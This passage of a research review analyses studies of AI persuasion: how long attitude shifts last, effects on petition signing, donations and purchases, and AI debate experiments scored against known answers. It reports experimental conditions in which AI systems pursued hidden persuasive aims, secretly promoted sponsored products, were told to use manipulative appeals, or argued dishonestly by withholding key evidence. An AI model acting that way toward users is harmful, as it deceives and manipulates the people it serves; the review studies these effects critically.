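and took b as the share of the immediate change that lasted. If every change lasted in full, b would be 1. If nothing lasted, they reasoned, it would be 0. They preferred this method because a small effect is hard to detect once most of it has faded. In their simulations it found a significant result 85% of the time, whereas comparing the two groups at the follow-up did so only 41% of the time.

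| Method | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|
| Individual changes, people who returned | 34% |
| Individual changes, assuming that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their first rating | 25% |
| Difference between the two groups at the follow-up | 26%, not significantly different from zero |

People's ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the AI, which can distort the first two estimates. A voter whose settled rating is 78 might carelessly click 70 the first time, then mark 78 after the conversation and again a month later. The AI had no effect on her, but this analysis would count her as permanently persuaded by 8 points. If the conversations had persuaded nobody, and the three sets of ratings were equally spread out and each pair had a correlation of 0.8, b would still be 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 0.44.

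Lin and colleagues left such slips out of their simulations, in which the AI caused every change between the first two ratings. They acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but argue that other causes are unlikely because the first two ratings were only minutes apart. The short gap, however, doesn't rule out errors in the first rating. The comparison between groups avoids this problem because people were assigned at random, but it is too imprecise to show that any of the shift in preference lasted. The 49% that Rabb and colleagues reported for antisemitic conspiracy theories also rests on individual changes, so it deserves similar caution.

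The results for voting intentions show how unstable these ratios can be. Immediately after the conversation, people who had talked with the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump AI. At the follow-up, the difference was still 3.0 points. But the corresponding effect on intentions to vote for Trump fell from 2.2 points to almost nothing. The same conversations therefore had a retention ratio of about 97% for the Harris question and 2% for the Trump question.

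*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, treats the third of the effect that persisted as evidence against the idea that the initial shifts were volatile and inconsequential. The lasting effect on intentions to vote for Harris gives this some support, but the one-third figure is less certain than it seems.

### Four months of retests

Sheen (2025), in the University of Waterloo master's thesis *Durable attitude change using active processing*, followed participants for longer. A chatbot based on GPT-3.5 argued about free trade and legal markets in human kidneys by appealing to consequences, moral duties or emotion, or by telling a story. Sheen measured attitudes straight after the conversation and again after one, seven and eighteen weeks.

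All four kinds of argument shifted attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted a week. After seven weeks only the stories still had a detectable effect, but after eighteen weeks there was still a detectable change across all participants combined. These results are compatible because combining groups can reveal an effect too small to detect in one group. The stories' effects may not have lasted better than those of the other arguments, since one effect can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them could easily be chance.

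Kidney markets raise a moral question with no agreed answer, like Ana's question about elephants. The thesis is evidence that an AI can change people's views on such questions for months, but not that the new views are better.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | Topic | Immediate effect (points) | Delay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | A conspiracy theory the person believed | About 17 | Two months | No significant loss |
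| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 13 | Five to six weeks | 49% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation | British political issues | 9 | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, message | British political issues | 6 | One month | 50% |
| Lin and colleagues | Presidential candidates | About 3 | Over a month | 26% to 34% |

The length of the delay can't explain the pattern, since the changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted best even though they were retested the latest. The topic is a more likely reason. Someone who drops a theory about the moon landings may not hear about it again for months, whereas an American voter in the autumn of 2024 could hardly avoid hearing about Trump and Harris. A conspiracy theory may also depend on a few factual claims that an AI can refute, while a preference for a candidate rests on party loyalty and many other things that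 a short chat doesn't affect.

The studies also selected participants differently. The conspiracy studies recruited believers, so regression to the mean can affect their retests, as it apparently did in the study of antisemitic theories. Hackenburg and colleagues did not recruit firm believers and chose the issues for the first conversation partly because public support for them was moderate.

Differences between AI models could also affect retention, but no model was tested on all these topics, so we can't separate the effect of the model from that of the topic. To do so, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different topics and models within one study, with the same delay and the same method of calculating retention.

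### Who returns, and what happens in between

The retention ratio also depends on what researchers assume about people who don't return. If an AI shifts 100 people by an average of 10 points, and the 80 who return have kept an average of 4, retention among those 80 is 40%. Retention for the whole group is 32% if the missing 20 all went back to their first rating, and 52% if they kept their full shift.

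Researchers often make the cautious assumption that people who missed the retest went back to their original views, as Lin and colleagues did for the 16% who didn't return. The true effect could be even smaller, since some of the missing people could have reacted against the AI and ended up further from its position than they began. Lin and colleagues found no sign that the side the chatbot took affected who came back. The one-month figures from Hackenburg and colleagues include only people who answered both times.

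Participants also encounter other information between the two measurements. If the persuasion group stays at 62 while a documentary takes the control group from 77 to 70, the treatment effect falls from 15 points to 8. The retention ratio is then 53%, although nobody in the persuasion group has gone back to their old view. Outside information can also raise the ratio if the conversation prompts people to read more on the subject and what they read reinforces their new opinion. That counts as a lasting effect of the conversation, but the AI's arguments caused only part of it. Lin and colleagues asked participants how closely they had followed election news, and found no clear evidence that this affected how much of their shift in candidate preference lasted.

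After a month, few people will remember exactly where they put a slider, so it is harder for them to repeat an earlier answer to be consistent. Demand effects are also weaker at a retest, though not necessarily absent, because people may still remember what the study was about and which side the AI took. If the wish to be consistent reduced the immediate effect but had worn off by the retest, the retention ratio would be too high.

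A retest of ratings also still relies on self-report. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, a referee pointed out that the study had not directly assessed real behaviour, such as turnout or donations.

### Lasting change without good reasons

A lasting change in belief doesn't show that the person reasoned their way into it, because a false claim can keep supporting a belief for as long as nobody corrects it. In the Swedish choice blindness research, people whose answers the researchers had secretly altered still leaned towards the false answers a week later. A well-reasoned change can also disappear quickly, for instance if the person hears a better argument the next day.

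In a second study, Sheen found that people with vivid memories of the AI conversation had changed their attitudes more, but that remembering the argument accurately made no difference. Some people may have been moved more by the experience than by the argument. Others may have weighed the argument properly, updated their view and then forgotten the details, as people usually do. What people remember is therefore little help in telling these two groups apart.

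A lasting change can also rest on selective facts. David Rand, a senior author on both the British and the American studies, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A voter misled this way could give the same rating a month later.

The most direct test of whether false beliefs persist would be to deceive people and retest them later, which is hard to justify. Costello and colleagues let an AI invent evidence for conspiracy theories but corrected the false claims within minutes, so their experiments can't show how long the beliefs would have lasted.

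## Petitions, donations and other actions

A retest can show that a changed rating lasts for weeks after a conversation, but not that it affects what the person does. Campaigns, charities and companies that use AI to persuade people mostly want votes, donations and sales. Some researchers have therefore started to record what participants do after talking with an AI, and to check whether the conversations that change ratings most also change behaviour most.

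### What the action costs

Ana could say she would sign a petition against the local elephant house, actually sign it with her name and email address, or give the campaign £5. Saying she would sign is a stated intention, like the conspiracy believers' willingness to unfollow certain accounts, and it takes no more effort than moving a slider.

Researchers can report a belief rating in a way that makes it look like an action. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes to universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations. They also expressed this as a 21-point shift in a hypothetical ballot, counting everyone who supported a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote. The 21-point figure still measures stated support, since nobody voted.

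Choices made on a screen are only slightly better. In *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 576 Americans talked about sustainability with one of four speaking avatars, typed to a text chatbot, or had no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. All four led people to pick more sustainable products than the control group did, but only the whale detectably improved environmental attitudes. Nobody bought or received a product, so choosing the greener one took no more commitment than agreeing with a statement. The results therefore may not show a gap between attitudes and behaviour.

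In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot told to promote sponsored books, 61.2% did. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions.

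Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created real interest, since people it had steered valued their books about as much as people who had chosen more freely. That is a reasonable reading, but most people in every condition preferred the dollar, so the chatbot's large effect was on a choice worth less than a dollar to most participants.

### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study of political action used real petitions from British campaign groups, on subjects including nuclear weapons, facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Across its two experiments, 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom gave 17,950 responses.

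1. Participants rated their support for a petition, and for the organisation behind it, on seven-point scales.
2. They talked for about seven minutes with an AI model, which had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling or antibiotics.
3. They rated their support again.
4. The researchers asked whether they wanted to sign. Those who did could open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and submit the form.

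Only people who completed the last step counted as having signed. The table shows the treatment effects on behaviour.

| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directing charity money to the petition's organisation instead of elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Giving away part of their own bonus | +4.9% of the bonus, or about 8p | Not measured |
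| Clicking a button up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The effects on signing are large for such a short conversation. The result for clicking is less robust, because it was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

As with other neutral-chat controls, the effects on signing include any effect of just spending seven minutes on the subject. The researchers did not store the names and addresses, so they could not check whether people had entered real ones.

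The second experiment used prompts designed to produce action, but they can't account for the whole rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points. Both experiments included a prompt telling the AI to give facts about the issue, and the effect of that prompt on signing also rose, from about 12 points to 16.2. Newer AI models, two new petitions or different participants could explain that increase.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may be hard to get people to have such conversations outside a paid survey. An experiment by Velez and colleagues supports this. They gave participants a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For one group, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against the person's view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, basic income had never come up in conversation for 40% of that group. The group's attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations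 on average, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues did not measure actions, so the effect of such a chatbot on petition signing is unknown.

### Attitudes and signatures

The petition study measured how each version of its persuasive AI affected both support for the petition and signing. If attitudes are a good guide to behaviour, these two effects should be positively correlated across versions, but neither experiment found a correlation significantly different from zero. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment, which had 15 versions made by combining five AI models with three kinds of prompt, and 0.18 in the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies.

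Some of the eight strategies aimed directly at action. One had the AI help people plan when and how they would act, and another led them from small commitments to larger ones. Others appealed to emotion, regret, or people's image of themselves as acting on their values. Two supplied information, one about the issue and the other about what one person's action could achieve. The last let the AI choose freely among all these methods and worked best, raising petition signing by 23.7 points.

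Facts about the issue changed attitudes the most, as in the earlier British experiments, but increased petition signing the least. In the first experiment, prompts asking for these facts raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but the increase in signing was almost the same (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, facts about the issue increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with about 20 for the other strategies.

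Support for the petition rose mostly among participants who had not supported it at the start, while signing rose mostly among those who had. A check indicated that this difference was not just because supporters had less room to raise their ratings. Political scientists distinguish between persuading people who disagree and mobilising people who already agree, and the AI seems to have done both. The analysis was exploratory, so the pattern needs a replication designed to test it.

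### How much a missing correlation shows

With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight, a correlation of 0.18 has an interval from about −0.60 to 0.79. Both experiments are therefore compatible with either a negative link or a fairly strong positive one. The uncertainty in the first experiment is probably greater than its interval suggests, because its 15 versions shared five models and three kinds of prompt and so were not independent.

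Noise adds to the problem. The researchers had to estimate each version's effects from a few hundred people, and errors in those estimates pull the correlation towards zero. If the errors in the two effects are unrelated,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(A × B),

where A is the share of the variation in estimated attitude effects that reflects real differences between versions, and B is the same share for signing. In the first experiment, with roughly 430 people per version, chance alone would typically put each signing figure off by about 2 points. If the real differences between versions were also about 2 points, B would be 0.5. With A at 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.32.

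The second experiment had about 1,000 people per strategy and was less noisy. The test statistic for differences in signing was 22.4, and chance alone would produce about 7. This suggests that noise accounts for roughly 30% of the variation, which would shrink a correlation by less than a fifth. The experiment's main weakness is that it compared only eight strategies.

The comparison of prompts is stronger evidence because it is a direct randomised contrast and doesn't depend on a handful of data points. A result about learning is also stronger evidence. Across the 15 versions, participants' ratings of how much they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support (confidence interval about 0.65 to 0.96) but at −0.15 with the effect on signing (about −0.62 to 0.39). The intervals don't overlap. Noise in the signing estimates could explain part of the gap, but facts seem to have been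 better at changing opinions than at getting people to sign.

Earlier research suggests a closer link between attitudes and behaviour. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared effect sizes within 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The messages' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Because it draws on so many studies, this finding deserves weight against two correlations based on 15 and eight points. But O'Keefe's studies compared variations in messages, whereas some of the AI strategies asked people to make plans and commitments. Unlike rewording a message, such techniques might affect action without affecting opinion.

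In the petition study, the most effective of the eight strategies for changing attitudes was the least effective at getting signatures, so choosing a strategy by its effect on attitudes can go wrong. The study doesn't show that effects on attitudes and behaviour are unrelated in general. Its correlations compare versions of the AI, not individuals, and supporters could be far more likely to sign than opponents even with a near-zero correlation between versions.

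### AI against professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional fundraisers. The 18 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for cash prizes. Participants had a text conversation with one of the canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, without being told which, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The control group had a non-political chat with an AI.

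In the revised version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p relative to the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. An earlier version put the effects at 17.2p and 6.4p. In both versions the AI's effect was about three times as large, but that ratio is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect in the earlier version ran from zero to 12.8p. The evidence that the AI raised donations more than the canvassers did is much firmer.

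The text format also suits an AI, since the canvassers could not use their voices or faces, paste in prepared answers, or type while waiting for a reply. The study shows that the AI was better at raising small sums by text chat, but it does not show that the AI would be better at door-to-door fundraising.

The same paper also tested how well canvassers changed political attitudes, and the AI outperformed them by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. The AI therefore ranked above canvassers on both attitudes and behaviour, though this is a single comparison and the AI had different instructions in the two experiments. Attitude ratings may be adequate for telling a strong persuader from a weaker one, but still be a poor way to choose between strategies that are about equally good at producing action.

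Participants also rated their partner on seven methods that might have led them to donate, such as stirring their emotions or helping them plan to donate. They rated the AI higher on all seven, although its instructions covered only one, explaining what a donation achieves. The AI may have used every method better, but people who liked their partner or had just given money may instead have rated everything higher. In that case, the ratings can't show why they gave.

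About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated. In the attitude experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so about 14% remained. If the same share of the donation effect had lasted, it would have been 3p, which this follow-up could easily have missed. The results therefore don't show that effects on giving fade faster than effects on opinions.

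### A test of manipulation

Google DeepMind measured both beliefs and actions in a larger laboratory evaluation, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The study tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The AI argued for one side of a public policy, one of two investment funds, or one of two food supplements. Some participants talked with a version told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked with a version that had the same hidden goal but was not told to use these techniques, and was told not to deceive. The control group read one-sided information cards.

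Each subject had two actions, one that only required agreeing to do something and one that involved giving up or risking bonus money. The table shows where the AI did detectably better than the cards.

| Subject | Beliefs | Agreeing to act | Spending or risking money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes (signing a petition) | No (donating) |
| Finance | Yes | No (seeing an adviser) | Yes (investing the bonus) |
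| Health | Only some changes of side, with the manipulative version | No (seeing an adviser) | No (buying a trial of the supplement) |

In health, the AI without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The AI's effect on actions also didn't depend simply on how demanding they were. In finance, it affected what people did with money but not whether they asked for advice, perhaps because people who had just discussed an investment with an AI saw less need for an adviser.

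For the policy results, the researchers offered each person a petition that matched their final opinion and counted signatures for the AI's side. This measure partly counts the effect on beliefs a second time. Suppose 50 out of 100 people end up on the AI's side after reading the cards and 60 after talking with the AI, and 40% of people on either side sign the petition they get. Signatures for the AI's side rise from 20 to 24, although the conversation made nobody more willing to act. The petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by offering everyone assigned to a cause the same petition, whatever they thought of it.

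People in India were more willing to act on health and policy than people in Britain or America, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. This doesn't necessarily mean that the AI influenced their actions more, because the comparison pools everyone in each country, including those who only read the cards. The difference could reflect different habits of giving or a different view of the researchers.

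Instructing the AI to manipulate people raised the share of its messages containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but mostly made no significant difference to beliefs or actions. So a signature or an investment is little evidence of how the AI obtained it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure the AI's methods separately from its effects on people.

### Acting without changing one's mind

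In the petition study, all eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 points, but their effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were not detectable. Some versions of the AI therefore produced many signatures with little or no change in stated belief, so signatures were not simply a more honest measure of belief than ratings.

Suppose 50 out of 100 people oppose keeping elephants in zoos, and 10 of those 50 would sign a petition against it anyway. One AI gives everyone facts about elephants' health, and 20 of the other 50 people come to oppose it too, but none of them cares enough to sign. A second AI changes nobody's opinion, but asks the 50 existing opponents to sign now, while they have a minute, and 20 more of them do. Accurate belief ratings would show an effect only for the first AI, and an accurate count of signatures would show one only for the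 second.

The second AI's signatures would mislead a researcher who wants to know what people believe, and the first AI's ratings would mislead a campaign that wants signatures. Researchers can tell these cases apart in a group by collecting both ratings and signatures, provided everyone gets the same petition, but this is harder with one person. If Ana signs after an AI has led her through a series of small commitments, she may have come to care more about elephants, or she may have found it awkward to refuse after agreeing to everything else.

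## Debates scored against known answers

Ana's signature on a petition would show that the AI affected her, but not whether it left her better informed. Belief ratings have the same limitation, as shown by the experiments in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories. Known-answer designs avoid this limitation by scoring each change of mind against an answer key.

Most experiments of this kind come from research on AI debate. Early ones hid a text from the judges and looked mainly at their final answers. Later ones also had judges answer before hearing any arguments, which shows who changed their minds and in which direction.

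### Stories the judges could not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. Researchers kept two options for each question, the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so a random guess would be right half the time.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had only 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Freelance writers had prepared an argument for each answer and picked out up to three supporting passages. Workers did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the passages. Adding the arguments brought no further gain, and workers who said they had read them were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them.

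In an earlier experiment, the writers worked separately, so they did not rebut each other's arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added rebuttals and let judges abstain. Judges who saw arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, while those who saw only the story and the passages were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

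*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first positive result, in an experiment that hid the story completely from the judges. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debating team. They could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no detectable advantage.

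The 10-point difference found with human debaters is modest evidence on its own (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time, so the comparison was not cleanly randomised.

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. For each turn, they generated 16 versions of the argument and used the one that another AI model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments. The 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, but accuracy with debate stayed between 86% and 92% across several batches, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the 28-point gap.

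Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguing models were when the judges were AIs. These judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Measuring only how often the judges agreed with a model would have shown persuasiveness increasing in both cases.

### How much depends on the hidden text

Critics can object that the facts the judges lacked would fit into a few quoted sentences, so any procedure that extracted those sentences would have helped. Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges support this objection. Accuracy was highest when judges saw verified quotes without arguments and lowest when they saw arguments without quotes. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with people, who benefited from the selected passages but not from the arguments. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verified evidence,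 a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a different story.

The amount of text revealed does not fully explain the difference, though. Michael and colleagues found that judges did worse in consultancy than in debate, even though human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than two debaters together and consultancy sessions lasted longer. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that would settle the question, while an opposing debater has an incentive to quote it. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all the human judges' mistakes. In 74% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The most common problem in debates was that the honest debater chose poor quotes.

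Judges may benefit more from seeing a case for each answer than from seeing the two sides rebut each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which an AI judge sees one consultant for each answer but the consultants do not respond to each other. On easier questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single consultant. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore remained without rebuttal.

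Debate has done less well when no text is hidden from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which found that debate without hidden information did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. It also cites a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 88% is therefore good evidence that debate can bring out facts from a hidden text, but weaker evidence that it helps people who have the facts and can't evaluate them.

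The hidden-text design has another drawback for research on belief change: the judges start with hardly any beliefs to change. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55% for each answer. Those judges were forming a view rather than changing an existing one, such as Ana's about elephants.

### Judges who answer twice

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. They recruited 68 judges in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Each judge marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating, went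 through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

| Judges | Accuracy with debate, before and after | Accuracy with consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

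Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points from before to after among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The abstract gives improvements of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical ones because it compares final accuracy under debate with final accuracy under consultancy, where mainstream judges got worse and sceptical judges got better. This difference between the groups may be due to chance, since a test of whether prior views altered debate's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

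Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and had Claude Opus 4.5 do the arguing. Each participant judged a single debate or consultancy. In the main debate result, based on 92 participants, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. With consultancy, based on 80 participants, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant. The paper's total of 507 participants covers five experiments.

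The 92 judges started below 50%, so even careless answering would have tended to raise their score. Their final score was not clearly better than chance, since 92 people guessing at random would score at least that far from 50% about one time in six. The evidence that the judges improved is therefore stronger than the evidence that they finished above chance.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. Another 89 judges answered one question before the debate and a different one on the same topic afterwards. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first and 58.4% on the second, and the researchers say that the benefit "transfers across related subtopics". The data don't establish this. The comparison with guessing had a p-value of 1.0 after correction for the number of tests, which is no evidence of an effect. The researchers also point out that these judges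 did about as well as those who answered the question the debate had covered. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from about 13 points worse to 15 points better, so a large loss of benefit is still possible.

### Counting the switches

Overall accuracy can hide a lot of movement. If 30 people switch from wrong to right and 30 switch from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same although 60 people changed their minds. Researchers therefore calculate two rates:

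beneficial update rate = judges who switched from wrong to right ÷ judges who started wrong

harmful update rate = judges who switched from right to wrong ÷ judges who started right.

Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions show how these work. In 223 of them, the consultant argued against the judge's first answer.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judges who switched |
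|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 62 (74.7%) |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 71 (50.7%) |

Of the 223 judges, 133 (60%) switched answers. The consultants were persuasive, but the overall rate doesn't show whether judges followed right consultants more often than wrong ones. The difference between the switching rates for right and wrong consultants measures judges' sensitivity to the truth. That difference was 24 percentage points, so judges were more willing to abandon a wrong answer than a right one.

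Their accuracy still fell, from 62.8% to 58.7%. If a is the share of judges who start out right, b the beneficial update rate and h the harmful one, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h.

With these figures, the change in accuracy is 0.372 × 0.747 − 0.628 × 0.507, or a fall of about 4 percentage points. More judges started right than wrong, so more of them could switch to a wrong answer than to a right one. When 63% of people start out right, the beneficial rate has to be about 1.7 times the harmful rate to keep accuracy level, and here it was only about 1.5 times as high. A group can therefore respond better to true arguments than to false ones and still become less accurate.

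The next table applies the same calculation to all the sessions in both studies, using counts that follow from the published percentages.

| | Rahman, debate | Rahman, consultancy | Carro, debate | Carro, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial update rate | 45% | 46% | 35% | 41% |
| Harmful update rate | 15% | 31% | 11% | 44% |
| Difference (points) | 30 | 15 | 25 | −3 |
| All judges who switched | 26% | 37% | 25% | 43% |
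| Change in accuracy (points) | +6.9 | −1.3 | +16.3 | −2.5 |

In both studies, consultancy changed more minds than debate but did not improve accuracy. Debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did, but far fewer judges gave up a right answer in debates, presumably because someone was defending it. Using the number of changed minds to measure success would therefore have favored consultancy.

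The difference between the rates can reflect more than how people respond to true arguments, because the judges who start wrong are different people from those who start right. Those who start wrong may be less sure of themselves and so more likely to switch whatever they hear. If a judge answers wrongly after misreading a claim, then reads it properly the second time, the corrected answer also counts as a beneficial update. To measure these effects, researchers would need a control group that answers twice with an unrelated conversation in between, and neither study reports one.

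In Carro and colleagues' debates, 19 judges switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one, which raised accuracy by 16 points. We can roughly estimate how much accuracy would have risen if those 23 people had switched regardless of the truth. Since 54 judges started wrong and 38 started right, we would expect about 13 or 14 switches to the right answer and 9 or 10 to the wrong one, a gain of about 4 points. The debate, or the judges' second thoughts, would then account for the other 12 points or so.

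### When the judge is an AI model

Both studies repeated their procedures with AI judges. Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge as a person with a given background and set of beliefs about COVID-19, and it reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people. When Carro and colleagues assigned no beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall was not quite statistically significant.

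These models started at about 85%, so they probably had most of the answers already and had less room to improve than the human judges. Assigning them false beliefs creates a different problem. Carro and colleagues told models to answer from a given point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions. A changed answer may then show that the model stopped playing a role, which is not the same as a person giving up a belief.

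### How sure the judges were

Right-or-wrong scoring misses some real changes, such as when a judge's confidence in a wrong answer falls from 90% to 50%. Rahman and colleagues therefore also measured the shift in confidence towards the truth. They weighted confidence by correctness, which amounts to counting it as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, and compared the totals before and after. This judge would go from −90 to −50, a shift of +40. A judge who went from 60% confidence in a wrong answer to 70% confidence in the right one would have a shift of +130.

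With debate, the average shift toward the correct answer was +14.6 for sceptical judges and +15.3 for mainstream ones. With consultancy, it was +6.9 for sceptical judges, which was not statistically significant, and −12.6 for mainstream ones. The average shift can be positive even when nobody has learned anything. If 63% of judges are right, and everyone keeps their answer but becomes 10 points more confident, the average shift is 0.63 × 10 − 0.37 × 10, or +2.6. That is too small to explain the result for debate, but people do tend to become more confident after hearing arguments. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly.

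Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated judge is right about 70% of the time when she says she is 70% sure. The Brier score penalises judges for confidence that turns out to be misplaced:

Brier score = average of (stated probability of being right − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A judge who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25.

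Rahman and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Some participants evidently used the low end of the 0 to 100 confidence scale to mean "unsure", even though someone guessing between two answers has a 50% chance of being right. The published rates imply that 17 of the 30 debate judges whose starting confidence was 40 or less were right. This makes the individual scores hard to interpret. Taken literally, the consultancy judges would have done better to say 50% every time. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more trustworthy than either score alone, since both groups used the same scale.

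Michael and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by asking judges to divide 100% between the two answers. They ranked the judges on a leaderboard by average score:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued.

Under this rule, judges get the best expected score by stating their true probabilities, which gives them a reason to be honest that an ordinary slider does not. A judge who put 50% on each answer and stopped at once would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies. Removing the penalty for continuing raises the consultancy average only to about −1.04. The consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, but they lost so much on confident mistakes that, even without the penalty, they scored no better than if they had always put 50% on each answer.

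Confidence can still help show which verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence in non-interactive debates, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of the verdicts on them were right. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the same cut-off raised accuracy from 61% to 74%.

### Persuaders who argued for right and wrong answers

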